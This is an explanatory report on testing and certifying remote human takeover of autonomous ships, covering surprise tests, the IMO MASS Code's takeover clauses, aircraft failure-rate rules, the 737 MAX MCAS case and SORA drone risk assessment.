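Waymo learned how its cars and remote agents would cope with a large power cut only when one happened. Designers would rather learn this from a test, but takeover tests have two built-in weaknesses. Scripted tests leave out hazards that nobody has imagined. And people who come to a simulator to take over from a machine expect it to fail, so the failure hardly surprises them.

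Testers can hide an event from the participants. They can also collect scenarios from people who know things the designers don't, which turns some of the designers' unknown unknowns into test cases. Hazards that nobody has thought of will appear only in operation.

### Eight operators and a job that does not exist yet

Engineers usually learn what a job requires by watching people do it. Nobody yet handles emergencies on autonomous ships as a job, so designers have to guess how the work will be done. Researchers call this the envisioned world problem. Designers often respond by building a prototype and testing it with likely users, but Asplund and Ulfvengren warn that a detailed prototype already fixes many design choices and supports only narrow conclusions.

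In their own think-aloud study of simulated ship failures, they therefore left much of the system unspecified. The screen showed a sea chart, each ship's sensor data and a colour-coded diagram of its faults. If participants wanted anything else, an interviewer supplied it verbally, or the participants explained whom they would phone. The interviewers did not tell participants which failure a scenario involved.

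The eight operators came from the Swedish Maritime Administration, which provides pilots and traffic information, and the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs road ferries. In one of the ten scenarios, a ship lost its engine, AIS and radar one after another. In another, worsening weather made several ships change route to avoid running aground, but one ship in danger kept its course.

Asplund and Ulfvengren conclude that designers should build the system for experts in maritime hazards, who need not be expert navigators. One participant joked that "a fifteen year old can do it", but the participants' reasoning about hazards was complex. Expertise also made it easy to explain warnings away. Some operators did not pursue a clear warning about another ship, and one dismissed a warning without realising that parts of the ship had broken down. That operator checked the ship's new route,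 noticed that it no longer ended at the same destination, and assumed that the ship could add the missing part later.

They also recommend directing the operator's attention and narrowing it as an accident gets closer. If a collision is imminent, the screen should show the two vessels and anything else in their way. If the danger is unclear, it can also show past movements and predicted tracks. Local knowledge matters too. One participant described a place where traffic staff try to keep ships from meeting in fog, a practice that an operator following a ship along a whole coast might not know about.

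Their last recommendation is to accept information from uncertain sources. Designers will probably restrict what information a ship accepts, to protect it from attack, but in an emergency the only warning may come from a member of the public. The system should pass on such a report and show how reliable it is. For example, if a fish farmer phoned to say that a ring might be adrift, the ring could appear on the fjord operator's chart marked as unconfirmed.

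The operator's best response depends on how much of the ship's automation still works. If most of it has failed, the operator needs direct control, without competing commands from the machine. If most of it works, Asplund and Ulfvengren prefer that the operator give the ship cues, as with the hesitating kayaker. Their proposal is reasonable, but they did not compare the results of giving cues with those of taking control.

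A study this small can suggest what to design for, but not how common a mistake is. Even if none of eight randomly chosen operators made a particular mistake, the true rate could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. The sessions were also unhurried, and the interviewers kept asking questions, which encouraged careful reasoning. Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend this flexible, less realistic approach for early design, but it would be a poor way to measure the maximum response time, T_MR.

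The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes research into how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations by autonomous vessels in time to act. The project's final report considers how a control centre might contribute to the safety assurance of truly autonomous ships. Diagnosis is difficult because designers intend ships to leave their planned route when they detect a hazard, so an unexpected turn may be a sign of a fault or of the ship working properly. A test should include both kinds of turn, as well as a ship that ought to turn and doesn't, like the one heading for the fish pen.

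### What announced drills can find

Drills can reveal unexpected problems even when everyone knows the scenario. In *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025), three mariners practised recovering a life vest from a Stockholm canal with MF Estelle, an automated ferry for up to 24 passengers. In one drill, the operator let the automation hold the ferry near the vest and forgot to cut power to the thrusters. The automation restarted them and pushed the vest away. In another, someone switched off the wrong pair of thrusters. A phone fell into the water during a call to shore. The ferry's laser scanner did not detect the vest, although it can pick up birds.

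The mariners also had to depart from the written procedure to complete the rescue. Bram and colleagues want new designs to preserve this ability to adapt. A test that marks every departure from the procedure as an error would work against that goal.

*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which several of the same researchers combined emergencies on the same ferry. A dummy fell overboard, a simulated battery fire forced the passengers off, and the remote operator lost control of the drifting ferry. The operator worked from the ferry's own bridge with the windows covered. At the busiest moments, the operator had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, which meant "too many external links". The operator felt calmer than in drills as captain on board, but warned that remote work could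 feel "a little like a video game" if the signs of danger were weak.

The researchers had briefed everyone on the scenarios beforehand, so the exercise could not show whether an operator who expected a quiet crossing would have understood what was happening. It was still useful for finding gaps in equipment and coordination, such as a fire-suppression system that nobody could activate from shore.

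### What surprise does to trained pilots

*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, tested this more directly with 45 airline pilots. The researchers briefed the pilots on how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The most important step is to push the nose down until the stall warning stops. The researchers then told the pilots to expect a familiarisation flight in a Boeing 737 simulator, with a missed approach at the end. During the descent, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

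All the pilots recovered, but only 10 of the 45 followed the full procedure, and only 19 kept the nose-down input until the warning stopped. One kept repeating "get the nose down" without doing it, and afterwards could not explain why. In later, announced tests, the average pilot performed well. Practice as well as warning explains the improvement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. It does show that knowing a procedure is weak evidence that someone will use it. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* gives a fatal example from 2009, when the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during an unexpected stall and overrode the aircraft's automatic protection.

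Less predictable practice can help pilots handle some surprises. Inside Science describes an experiment in which Dutch researchers told one group of pilots which control problems they would face in training and left another group to work out what the problems were. The second group's practice was also more varied. In a later surprise test, the pilots lost most of the power in one engine and then most of their rudder control. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the other group. But when the surprise was a false airspeed reading, unrelated to anything they had practised, the groups did not differ significantly.

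This suggests that practising with towlines and cables could help the fjord operators deal with a drifting net, but might do little to help them with a completely different kind of problem. Similarly, an operator's success in one surprise test is limited evidence of how they will do in the next.

Testers should also separate surprise from startle. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. They added sets of numbers at uneventful moments so that pilots could not use the task to predict when something would happen. Each additional point on a five-point startle scale was associated with responses 49 milliseconds slower, while surprise had no significant separate effect. A main display that went blank slowed the pilots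 only briefly, but a false stall alarm that kept sounding had a longer effect.

A delay of 49 milliseconds hardly matters on a ship. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their surprising events were too simple to make pilots rethink what was happening. Similarly, a loud alarm in a control centre may startle an operator without testing whether they can understand an unfamiliar situation.

Pilots can also learn to manage startle. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, reports that pilots who used a startle-management technique in a simulator collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. If operators do badly in a surprise test, the remedy may therefore be to change the training as well as the software.

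### A test procedure for the fjord ship

A surprise test for the container ship could follow these steps:

1. Ask people outside the design team to write the scenarios. A fish farmer, a pilot, a rescue crew and an engineer from another company could read the concept of operations and look for ways the ship might come to harm. The designers and operators should not see the results before the test.
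2. Hide the events in ordinary work. Operators agree in advance that some simulated watches may contain undisclosed events, but not which ones. Many watches should contain none, because trainees can often guess from a simulator's usual pattern what is coming.
3. Treat each operator's first encounter with an event as the main result. Repeat runs are useful for training, but by then the operator knows what to look for.
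4. Combine failures that could share a cause. The storm that breaks up the fish farm might also weaken the data link and make both of the operator's other ships ask for help.
5. Remove or falsify some of the information. The camera picture might freeze, or the chart might label the gap between the workboats as clear. This tests whether operators check one source against another.
6. Measure understanding as well as time. Testers can pause the simulation and ask what lies ahead, what the ship will do next and who is steering. They should also pause at uneventful moments, so that a pause doesn't signal trouble.

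The records should show when the operator first looked at the floats, what they thought the floats were, and whether their order removed the danger.

Comparing hazard lists from two groups of outside writers also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both groups missed. Suppose one group lists 20 hazards and the other lists 15, with five on both lists. The second group found a quarter of the first group's hazards (5/20). If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 15/(5/20) = 60 in total. Together the groups listed 30, so about 30 remain. This assumes that the groups worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to think of. In practice, both groups will think of the obvious hazards and overlook some of the same obscure ones, so the number remaining is probably higher.

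Each trial of a surprise event also needs an operator who has not encountered it before. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of operators would handle a particular event, testers need 29 operators who all succeed on their first attempt, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A control centre with 12 operators could show only that the success rate is at least 78%, even if all 12 succeeded. The centre would also have to keep them from telling each other about the test.

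### Learning from operation

Once the ship is in service, its owner should log every intervention and near miss. Each entry should record the conditions, what the automation planned to do, what the operator saw and did, and when. Engineers can then replay the event without the operator's action to see what would have happened. The log should also include odd events reported by other people, and someone should review a random sample of apparently uneventful crossings. These can reveal hazards the control centre never noticed.

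Reviewers then decide whether each event belongs to a known kind. They should define kinds by the response required, which is also how kinds are defined for the Good–Turing estimate of how often new ones appear. An event also counts as new if a familiar object has an effect the designers did not foresee.

A safety indicator is a measurement that shows when a design assumption may be failing. The limits below are invented. In practice, the team should set the limits before looking at the data, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome result.

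| Assumption | Measurement | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous object shows on at least one sensor | Dangerous objects that people found but no sensor detected | There is one confirmed case |
| No more than 1% of operator responses take over 192 seconds | Slow responses in the last 100 takeovers | There are four |
| An operator is rarely busy when another ship calls | Share of calls that arrive while the operator is busy | It exceeds 5% in a month |
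| Operators investigate alerts before dismissing them | Alerts dismissed without opening the camera picture | They exceed one in ten |

One counterexample disproves the assumption about sensors. The assumption about slow responses concerns a rate, so the team could see an increase that isn't real or miss one that is. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of four or more slow responses in 100 is about 2%. If the rate has risen to 5%, the team will detect the change with a limit of four only about 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to three would raise this to 88%, but would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 8%. At two takeovers a week, the team would need almost a year to collect 100 responses, so it should also investigate each slow response individually.

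The team should narrow the operational envelope at once, and investigate afterwards, if a failed assumption could lead to death or the loss of the ship and no other safeguard compensates. If the harm would be minor, or an independent safeguard still works, the ship can continue while the team investigates. When the team narrows the envelope, it should specify what evidence would allow it to widen the envelope again, since otherwise commercial pressure may determine when that happens. Narrowing also has risks, because extra calls to the operator add to their workload and a detour may take the ship through busier water.

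Other operators can learn from these records too. The International Maritime Organization plans an experience-building phase for its code, and robotaxi companies have reporting duties.

### From a log entry to a revised rule

Suppose the fjord operator notices the fish pen in time. The invented log entry reads:

*06:41. Transit at 10 knots. Alert: low confidence, vessel 2. Operator opened camera picture and saw floats between two workboats. Ordered ship to hold position at 06:44. Workboat confirmed by radio that a fish-farm net was adrift. No damage.*

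Engineers replay the event without the operator's order, and the ship steers into the net. They then replay it with both workboats classified confidently, and the ship sends no alert. The original alert was therefore lucky, because the software's low confidence in its classification of one boat had nothing to do with the net.

The reviewers record a new kind of event, "hidden connection between visible objects", which is broader than "fish pen" and also covers towlines and cables. The event disproves the assumption that every dangerous object shows on a sensor, so the team narrows the envelope the same day. The automation may no longer take the ship between two stationary vessels less than half a mile apart.

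The team next checks how often the restriction would apply. In the last 1,200 crossings, the ship made 310 such passages, 290 of them through moorings near one quay. Asking the operator to approve each one would mean about one call every four crossings, and operators might soon approve passages without looking. The operator already steers at the quay, so the team extends that part of the journey to include the moorings, which leaves 20 calls over the same 1,200 crossings.

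In the temporal logic used earlier for the ship's rules, the new one is

G (gap → (¬enter W clear)).

Here "gap" means the planned track runs between two such vessels outside the moorings, "enter" means the ship is between them, and "clear" means the operator's confirmation for that gap is in force. Without confirmation, the ship stays out. At 10 knots, the request must come at least 1,290 metres before the gap, the distance calculated earlier for a 192-second response.

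The team also has to define what counts as confirmation. An operator who only glanced at the camera picture could miss the floats, so the rule requires the operator to radio one of the boats and ask whether anything lies between the two. If neither boat answers, the ship goes round both.

The team then tests the rule on operators who have not heard about the incident, using new scenarios from outside writers. The ship stays clear of a towline and a cable. But in another scenario, a fish-farm ring is adrift with only one workboat beside it, and the rule never applies because there is no gap between two vessels.

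For this case, the team narrows the envelope further. After a storm, the ship may sail only in daylight, at no more than six knots, and with an operator watching it continuously, until every fish farm along the route has reported that its rings are in place. These limits do not cover a ring that breaks loose in calm weather.

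## Certifying ships

The fjord ship's owner can keep it out of suspicious gaps from the same day, but the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, approved it with the old limits. Suppose the flag state approved it under the MASS Code, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The new limits change the concept of operations, so the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The flag state may decide how much work that involves.

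### A voluntary code

The Code applies to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and to the remote operations centres that serve them. It is meant for cases where the flag state considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships, government ships on non-commercial service, high-speed cargo craft or passenger ferries. Strictly, it does not cover the fjord ship either, because chapter I applies to international voyages, but a flag state can still use the Code for a domestic ship.

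The Code's provisions apply to individual functions, although the approval process covers the whole ship. A fully crewed ship can come under the Code if software navigates it or someone ashore runs its engines.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but no government has to use it. According to IMO (2026), work on a binding version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept its 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit the date.

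### From concept to certificate

For the fjord ship, the five approval steps would go roughly as follows:

1. In preliminary design development, the owner submits the concept of operations, early design documents and a high-level risk assessment. The owner also drafts an approval basis, the requirements that the ship will have to meet.
2. For preliminary design approval, the owner adds a full risk assessment, a list of departures from the ordinary rules, and a test plan. A task summary shows what people and software each do in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the flag state to judge the operators' workload.
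3. During testing, simulation can support full-scale trials but not replace them. Remote operators take part. Provisional certificates can allow the ship to start operating for a limited period in a limited area, with extra safeguards.
4. For final approval, the owner links the test results to the plan and justifies each departure from the ordinary rules. Surveyors then inspect the ship and the control centre.
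5. In operation, surveyors return every year, and may make extra visits after changes such as a major software update.

The steps can overlap, and a flag state may accept a different process altogether.

The benchmark throughout is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which the Code does not quantify. On a conventional ship in the fjord, an officer on the bridge might notice a row of floats that no designer had listed as a hazard. An applicant who claims equal safety is therefore claiming, among other things, that the new arrangement is as good at detecting unexpected hazards. This ability is much harder to measure than stopping distance.

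The owner and the flag state agree on a risk assessment method, such as STPA or RBAT. The assessment should cover the control centre as well as the ship. It should lead to protective measures that are mostly independent, with more of them where the risk is higher. These measures have to deal with both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a storm that weakens the data link while rain hides small boats from the sensors.

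The ship and the control centre receive separate certificates. The ship's certificate comes with a record of its limits, fallback states, contingency plans and approved control centres. A centre needs one certificate for each ship it operates, so the fjord centre needs three. It also needs three documents setting minimum staffing, and a master plan for covering the watches on all three ships. If an emergency overwhelms the centre, it may hand a ship over only to another centre that already has a certificate for that ship.

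Adding a ship can undermine an earlier approval even if nothing about the first ship changes. The Code gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship, and notes that adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. In the worked time budget, the automation can wait 78 seconds in fog at 10 knots. An operator who is already following the ship needs 52 seconds, but one who has to turn away from another ship and start afresh needs 97. An approval that was sound for one ship therefore holds for two only if the operator is already following the ship that needs a takeover. The Norwegian shore centre that went from one approved vessel to two in 2025 did so before the Code existed.

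The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It says only that a review "may be necessary", so a flag state could approve a second ship without a review.

### What the takeover clauses leave open

| Clause | Requirement | Left to the flag state |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7.3 | A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode and has the means to intervene | Which means are adequate, and how many ships one master may have |
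| 8.7.4 | Operators get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take charge | How much time, in which situations, and what to show |
| 8.7.2 | Operators are always able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task" | How to test this, and how much risk to accept in practice |
| 16.5 | The navigation override is simple, independent and immediate | How much equipment it may share, and how much delay on the data link still counts as immediate |
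| 18.2.5 | Only one location has control, ship and shore both show which, and nobody loses control during a transfer | Who prevails in a dispute, and how long to wait for a station that does not reply |
| 8.5 | Going beyond a fallback state activates a contingency plan | Which events need a plan, and what it contains |

The Code calls for software that lets operators take over in a time frame that "minimizes risk and disruption". This is hard to measure, and no clause gives a takeover time in seconds.

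A flag state could interpret "ample time" to mean that the response deadline, T_DL, exceeds the maximum response time, T_MR, but it would still have to decide which response time to use as T_MR. In clear weather, the fjord ship's automation can wait 136 seconds for the operator to respond. The ship passes if the flag state accepts the owner's budget of 97 seconds for the operator, but fails if it requires the 99th percentile from the earlier example, 192 seconds.

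IMO describes the first two parts of the Code as prescriptive and the third as goal-based. "Ample time" is in the second part, so it counts as prescriptive, although nobody can check it without first agreeing on a number. The clauses on override and transfer are in the goal-based part, but they come with "expected performances" that are easier to test. For example, a surveyor can ask operators at two control stations to take the helm at once and see whether the ship accepts orders from both.

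The master may be ashore if nobody is on the ship, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or equipment to carry out that responsibility. The law of the sea already requires a flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships. It also requires masters to help people in distress, which a master ashore can do only if the ship has rescue equipment that works without a crew. Leite Neves da Luz therefore treats the takeover clauses as a way for flag states to check that people ashore can actually command the ship. The Code does not settle who is legally liable if they cannot.

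### Duties that stop at the foreseeable

Many of the Code's duties apply only to events that somebody could anticipate. The operational envelope should include "all reasonably foreseeable degraded states". Documents on each function's operational design domain (ODD) should list "reasonably foreseeable" malfunctions. Fallback states deal with failures or conditions identified during design, and the company's procedures cover foreseeable operating conditions.

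The limit makes sense, because nobody can submit a plan for an event they have not imagined, and a surveyor could not check one. The risk assessment goes a little further because it should consider systemic hazards, and the Code defines systemic failure to include "unforeseen interactions or dependencies" between parts of a system. This gives analysts a reason to look for surprises within the ship and its control centre, but less reason to consider external ones, such as fish farms.

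Contingency plans apply where fallback states end, but only to emergencies that someone has thought of beforehand. The company has to draw them up for "all expected emergency conditions", and the form attached to the ship's certificate has columns for what activates each plan and for its "predefined actions".

The range of events a plan covers then depends on how broadly that condition is worded. "Thruster failure in high wind" covers one event, while "The ship cannot hold position, whatever the reason" also covers a rope round the propeller or a collision with a drifting barge, and anchoring and calling a tug might work for all of them. The Code allows people to adjust emergency procedures "appropriately as needed", so an operator who improvises is not breaking the rules. But even the broad plan does not apply to the fish pen until the ship is caught in it, because the ship's status is normal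 before then.

People's duties have no such limit. The master is responsible at all times, and operators should always be ready. Together, the clauses assign the machine the situations its designers foresaw and leave the rest to the operator. The net is therefore left to whoever is on watch and the override. The Code calls for an effective watch, with tasks designed to keep people attentive, but it does not specify how often an operator with three ships should look at each camera picture.

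### Always prepared, without risk

According to clause 8.7.2, operators should always be able and prepared to take over because a ship operating without any human interaction has limitations. The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because a ship's need for help is not evidence that a person can provide it.

The evidence on human performance is discouraging. Some of the Swedish operators explained away clear warnings, and most of the airline pilots surprised by a stall did not follow the full recovery procedure. None of these people worked in a certified control centre, and good training and displays should improve on their results. But it is hard to believe that any centre could meet a standard of "always", or that any takeover is entirely without risk.

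A flag state could not approve anything if it took the clause literally, and would have no standard to apply if it treated the clause as an aspiration. Under the Code, fallback states should not create an "intolerable risk", which is a more workable test. The binding version could apply the same test to takeovers. Applicants would then have to show how often their operators take over too late, and what the ship does when that happens.

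Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that defining ships as autonomous contradicts requiring human oversight, and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Under the adopted definition, equipment is autonomous if it can determine its own actions "under specified conditions". This mostly avoids the objection because an operator can still be on standby, but the practical difficulty begins when those conditions stop holding and nobody notices.

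### The case for leaving out the numbers

A single takeover time for all ships would be a poor rule. Sixty seconds, for example, would be far too short for a crew asleep on the open ocean and too long for a ship 30 seconds from a quay. A fixed limit could also encourage designers to count a quick button press as a takeover, whether or not the operator understood the situation.

In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis defends the voluntary, goal-based approach on similar grounds. Kasimatis writes for DNV, a class society, which sets technical standards for ships and surveys them on behalf of flag states. Kasimatis argues that rules for systems ranging from decision support on an ordinary bridge to steering a ship entirely from shore need to mature through practice. Detailed rules written in 2026 might also fit that year's equipment too closely.

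The drawback is that much depends on who judges the ship. Delegates pointed out to IMO that many developing countries are short of the technical expertise and institutions needed to oversee these ships. An owner whose ship fails one flag state's assessment can apply to another, although a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag and the new flag state must check for itself that the ship meets the requirements.

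The binding code could take a middle course and prescribe the calculation but not the result. Each applicant would state T_DL and T_MR for every type of operation, say which percentile of operators T_MR covers, and describe how they measured it. Flag states would then be judging the same quantities, even if they still disagreed about what is ample.

### Turning goals into evidence

Class societies currently do much of the certification work. According to Kasimatis, DNV's frameworks cover the concept, the individual systems, remote operation, the company's management and the competence of operators. They turn the Code's general expectations into an assurance case for each project, a structured argument that supports every claim with evidence. DNV sells these assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Even so, a phrase like "ample time" means little until someone breaks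 it down into testable claims.

For the fjord ship at 10 knots, an assurance case for "ample time" might contain these claims:

- The sensors detect a small boat at 1,290 metres or more in any permitted visibility. The evidence would come from trials with real boats in different weather.
- No more than one operator in a hundred needs longer than 192 seconds. Surprise tests would support this at first, and the ship's own log later.
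- If nobody answers, the ship begins to stop while it is still at least 300 metres from the obstacle, and comes to rest before reaching it. Testers would check this at full scale, with the operator told to ignore the request.

All three claims concern obstacles that the ship detects. The argument also assumes that every dangerous object shows on at least one sensor, which no trial can establish. An honest assurance case would list this as an open assumption and state that the operator's watch is the only protection if it is false, so that the flag state knows what risk it is accepting.

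Ships already in service provide some evidence, mostly about automation with people close at hand. The *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship built to sail autonomously, has operated under human supervision since 2022, Kasimatis reports. It entered service four years before the Code, so its original approval did not involve the five steps. Its years of operation can show how well the automation works on a familiar route. They show less about takeovers, unless someone has recorded each time a person stepped in and worked out what the ship would otherwise have done.

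The second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to IMO, and aims to lay the groundwork for commercial service. With two centres, the project could test transferring a ship from one centre's crew to the other's while it is under way.

### The experience-building phase

IMO's member states agreed in May 2026 to an experience-building phase, in which they will collect evidence from the use of the voluntary Code before making it binding, but they ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the committee's next meeting as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December the committee had decided nothing further.

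The draft instructions for that meeting include a framework for the phase, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. The working group should also consider a Saudi Arabian proposal, which the committee had put off until this phase, to cover human–automation interaction in the Code. That postponement is unfortunate because the Code most needs detail in its takeover clauses. Even if the committee agrees on everything in December, there will be only between one and two years of reports to learn from before work on the binding version is due in 2028.

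The content of the reports matters more than the number of voyages they cover. Leite Neves da Luz argues against just counting voyages without casualties, and wants the phase to test attempted overrides under time pressure, poor data links, and alerts from several ships at once. Near misses and failed interventions may be the most informative, because they show where a master's authority stops working in practice. Companies have an obvious reason not to report such events, so the template should explicitly include them.

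Pooling the reports would also provide enough takeovers to show whether late ones are rare. At two takeovers a week, the fjord ship would need 29 years to collect the roughly 3,000 that could show that fewer than one in a thousand is late. Thirty similar ships could collect that many in a year, but only if their owners define a takeover, and a late one, in the same way. The standard feedback form that Japan has proposed would be a first step.

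The Code's minimum period for storing logs, 30 days, is too short for this plan, though it may be enough for investigators after an accident. In 30 days the fjord ship would record eight or nine takeovers, and its safety team needs 100 to judge whether operators are getting slower. An owner who deleted older logs would still comply with the Code but would have almost nothing to report.

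## Certifying aircraft

Aircraft certification uses numbers rather than phrases such as the MASS Code's "ample time". Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show how rarely each dangerous failure will occur, down to once in a billion flight hours. These numbers cover the equipment. Analysts usually assume that the pilots who are supposed to deal with a failure will succeed every time.

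### What a pilot's reaction is worth

European and American rules for large aeroplanes rank failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people badly hurt | 1 in 10 million |
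| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

Ranking failures by effect helps analysts account for failures whose causes they don't anticipate. An analyst can list "loss of all airspeed data" without knowing that ice crystals could cause it, as they did on Air France 447. But the analyst still has to add up the rates of the individual causes to estimate how often the failure will occur, and missing a cause makes the estimate too low.

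A separate rule for the cockpit requires that pilots have the information and controls they need, in a usable form. The equipment must also behave predictably, let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task, and help them manage their own mistakes.

Pilot action can count as a safeguard if the crew get a clear indication, have enough time, can still do their other work and need no exceptional skill or strength. Regulators do not think anyone can usefully quantify crew error, so once evaluators have judged a task reasonable, analysts may set its probability of success to one.

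Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and destroys the aircraft unless the pilots respond correctly. If every crew responds correctly, the effect is no worse than major and the design just meets its target. If one crew in 100 fails to, the fault destroys an aircraft once every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Meeting that limit requires that no more than one crew in 10,000 fail. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 surprised crews without a failure.

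### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the electric trim motor. It assumed they would react in about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

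False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS's nose-down movements more than 20 times, but the crew never switched off the trim motor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying, and switched the motor back on.

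Unwanted activation of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was a known hazard, and there was a known way to counter it. According to the NTSB's 2019 recommendations, Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not reproduced the sensor failure that could cause such an activation. On the accident flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which one of several problems mattered.

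The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could produce when assuming that crews will respond promptly. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking such assumptions, and wanted standards for diagnostic tools that would show crews which problem to deal with first.

Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. A law passed that December requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The redesign made the aircraft depend less on pilots reacting quickly, which is a sounder fix than estimating their reaction time more accurately.

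### When the pilot disappears

A drone can lose contact with its remote pilot mid-flight if the command link fails. Aviation standards therefore rate the link by how long a message exchange takes, how often the link is available, how likely an exchange is to finish once it has begun, and how often a corrupted message goes undetected. Designers can use these ratings to estimate how often the link will be lost, and they have to program the drone's response in advance.

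A large drone that loses its control link might hold its last approved course for a few minutes in case the link returns, then fly to an agreed point, circle, and land at an agreed place. In the United States, it also switches its transponder to code 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers to the lost link. The controllers know the plan beforehand and can clear the airspace, which is a good reason to keep the procedure simple. A drone that calculated a new route might find a better one, but nobody else would know it in advance.

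Suppose a small drone is inspecting fish farms in a fjord after a storm, with instructions to return to the quay if it loses its link. The storm-damaged radio mast collapses, and a rescue helicopter lands on the quay. The procedure leads the drone towards the helicopter, and the drone's remote pilot, who could see the problem, cannot intervene without the link.

The remaining protection is detect-and-avoid equipment, which takes over a pilot's job of looking out for other aircraft, using radar, cameras or the signals that aircraft broadcast. On many large drones, the equipment first advises the remote pilot to keep a comfortable distance, then manoeuvres automatically as a last resort. When the link is down, only the automatic manoeuvre is available.

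### A small SORA example

European operators of medium-risk drones usually assess them with SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), a method written by a group of national aviation authorities. It starts from the area where the operator plans to fly. The contingency volume surrounds this area. A drone there is off its plan but still under control, and a prepared procedure should bring it back. The planned area and the contingency volume together form the operational volume. The ground-risk buffer lies outside the operational volume, where the drone might come down if control is lost.

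The fish-farm drone is 1.5 metres across and flies at 20 metres per second, 100 metres up. These figures are invented. If the autopilot turns it back automatically, the contingency volume needs 7 metres for position errors, 20 metres for a one-second reaction, and 50 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared:

7 + (20 × 1) + 20²/(2 × 4) = 77 metres.

Under SORA's simplest rule, the ground-risk buffer is as wide as the drone's maximum height. That height is 130 metres, including a 30-metre vertical margin, so the operator has to count the people living within 207 metres of the planned area. At most 30 people per square kilometre live along this shore, which gives a drone of this size and speed a ground risk class of 4. In airspace with little traffic, and without further safeguards, the operation is assigned assurance level III on a scale from I to VI.

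If the procedure relies on a remote pilot who needs ten seconds to respond, the contingency volume grows to 257 metres and the total to 387 metres. A village 300 metres away, with 300 people per square kilometre, now falls inside. The ground risk class rises to 5 and the assurance level to IV, so the operator has to meet stricter requirements with stronger evidence. The MASS Code does not tighten its requirements when the response is slow.

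The boundary also works without a list of hazards, because the drone turns back whether a gust, a software error or a mistaken command took it there. But the drone needs an accurate position reading. If someone transmits false satellite signals, the drone can cross every boundary while its position display shows it safely inside.

### Drone rules in the making

Most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with standing rules. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet and within approved boundaries, and would take off from sites with controlled access (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). They could not carry people (DLA Piper, 2025).

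The Part 108 rule is not final. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 while the text was still under a White House review that began on 10 July. An executive order had set an earlier deadline of 1 February, and DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay since then to a dispute over right of way.

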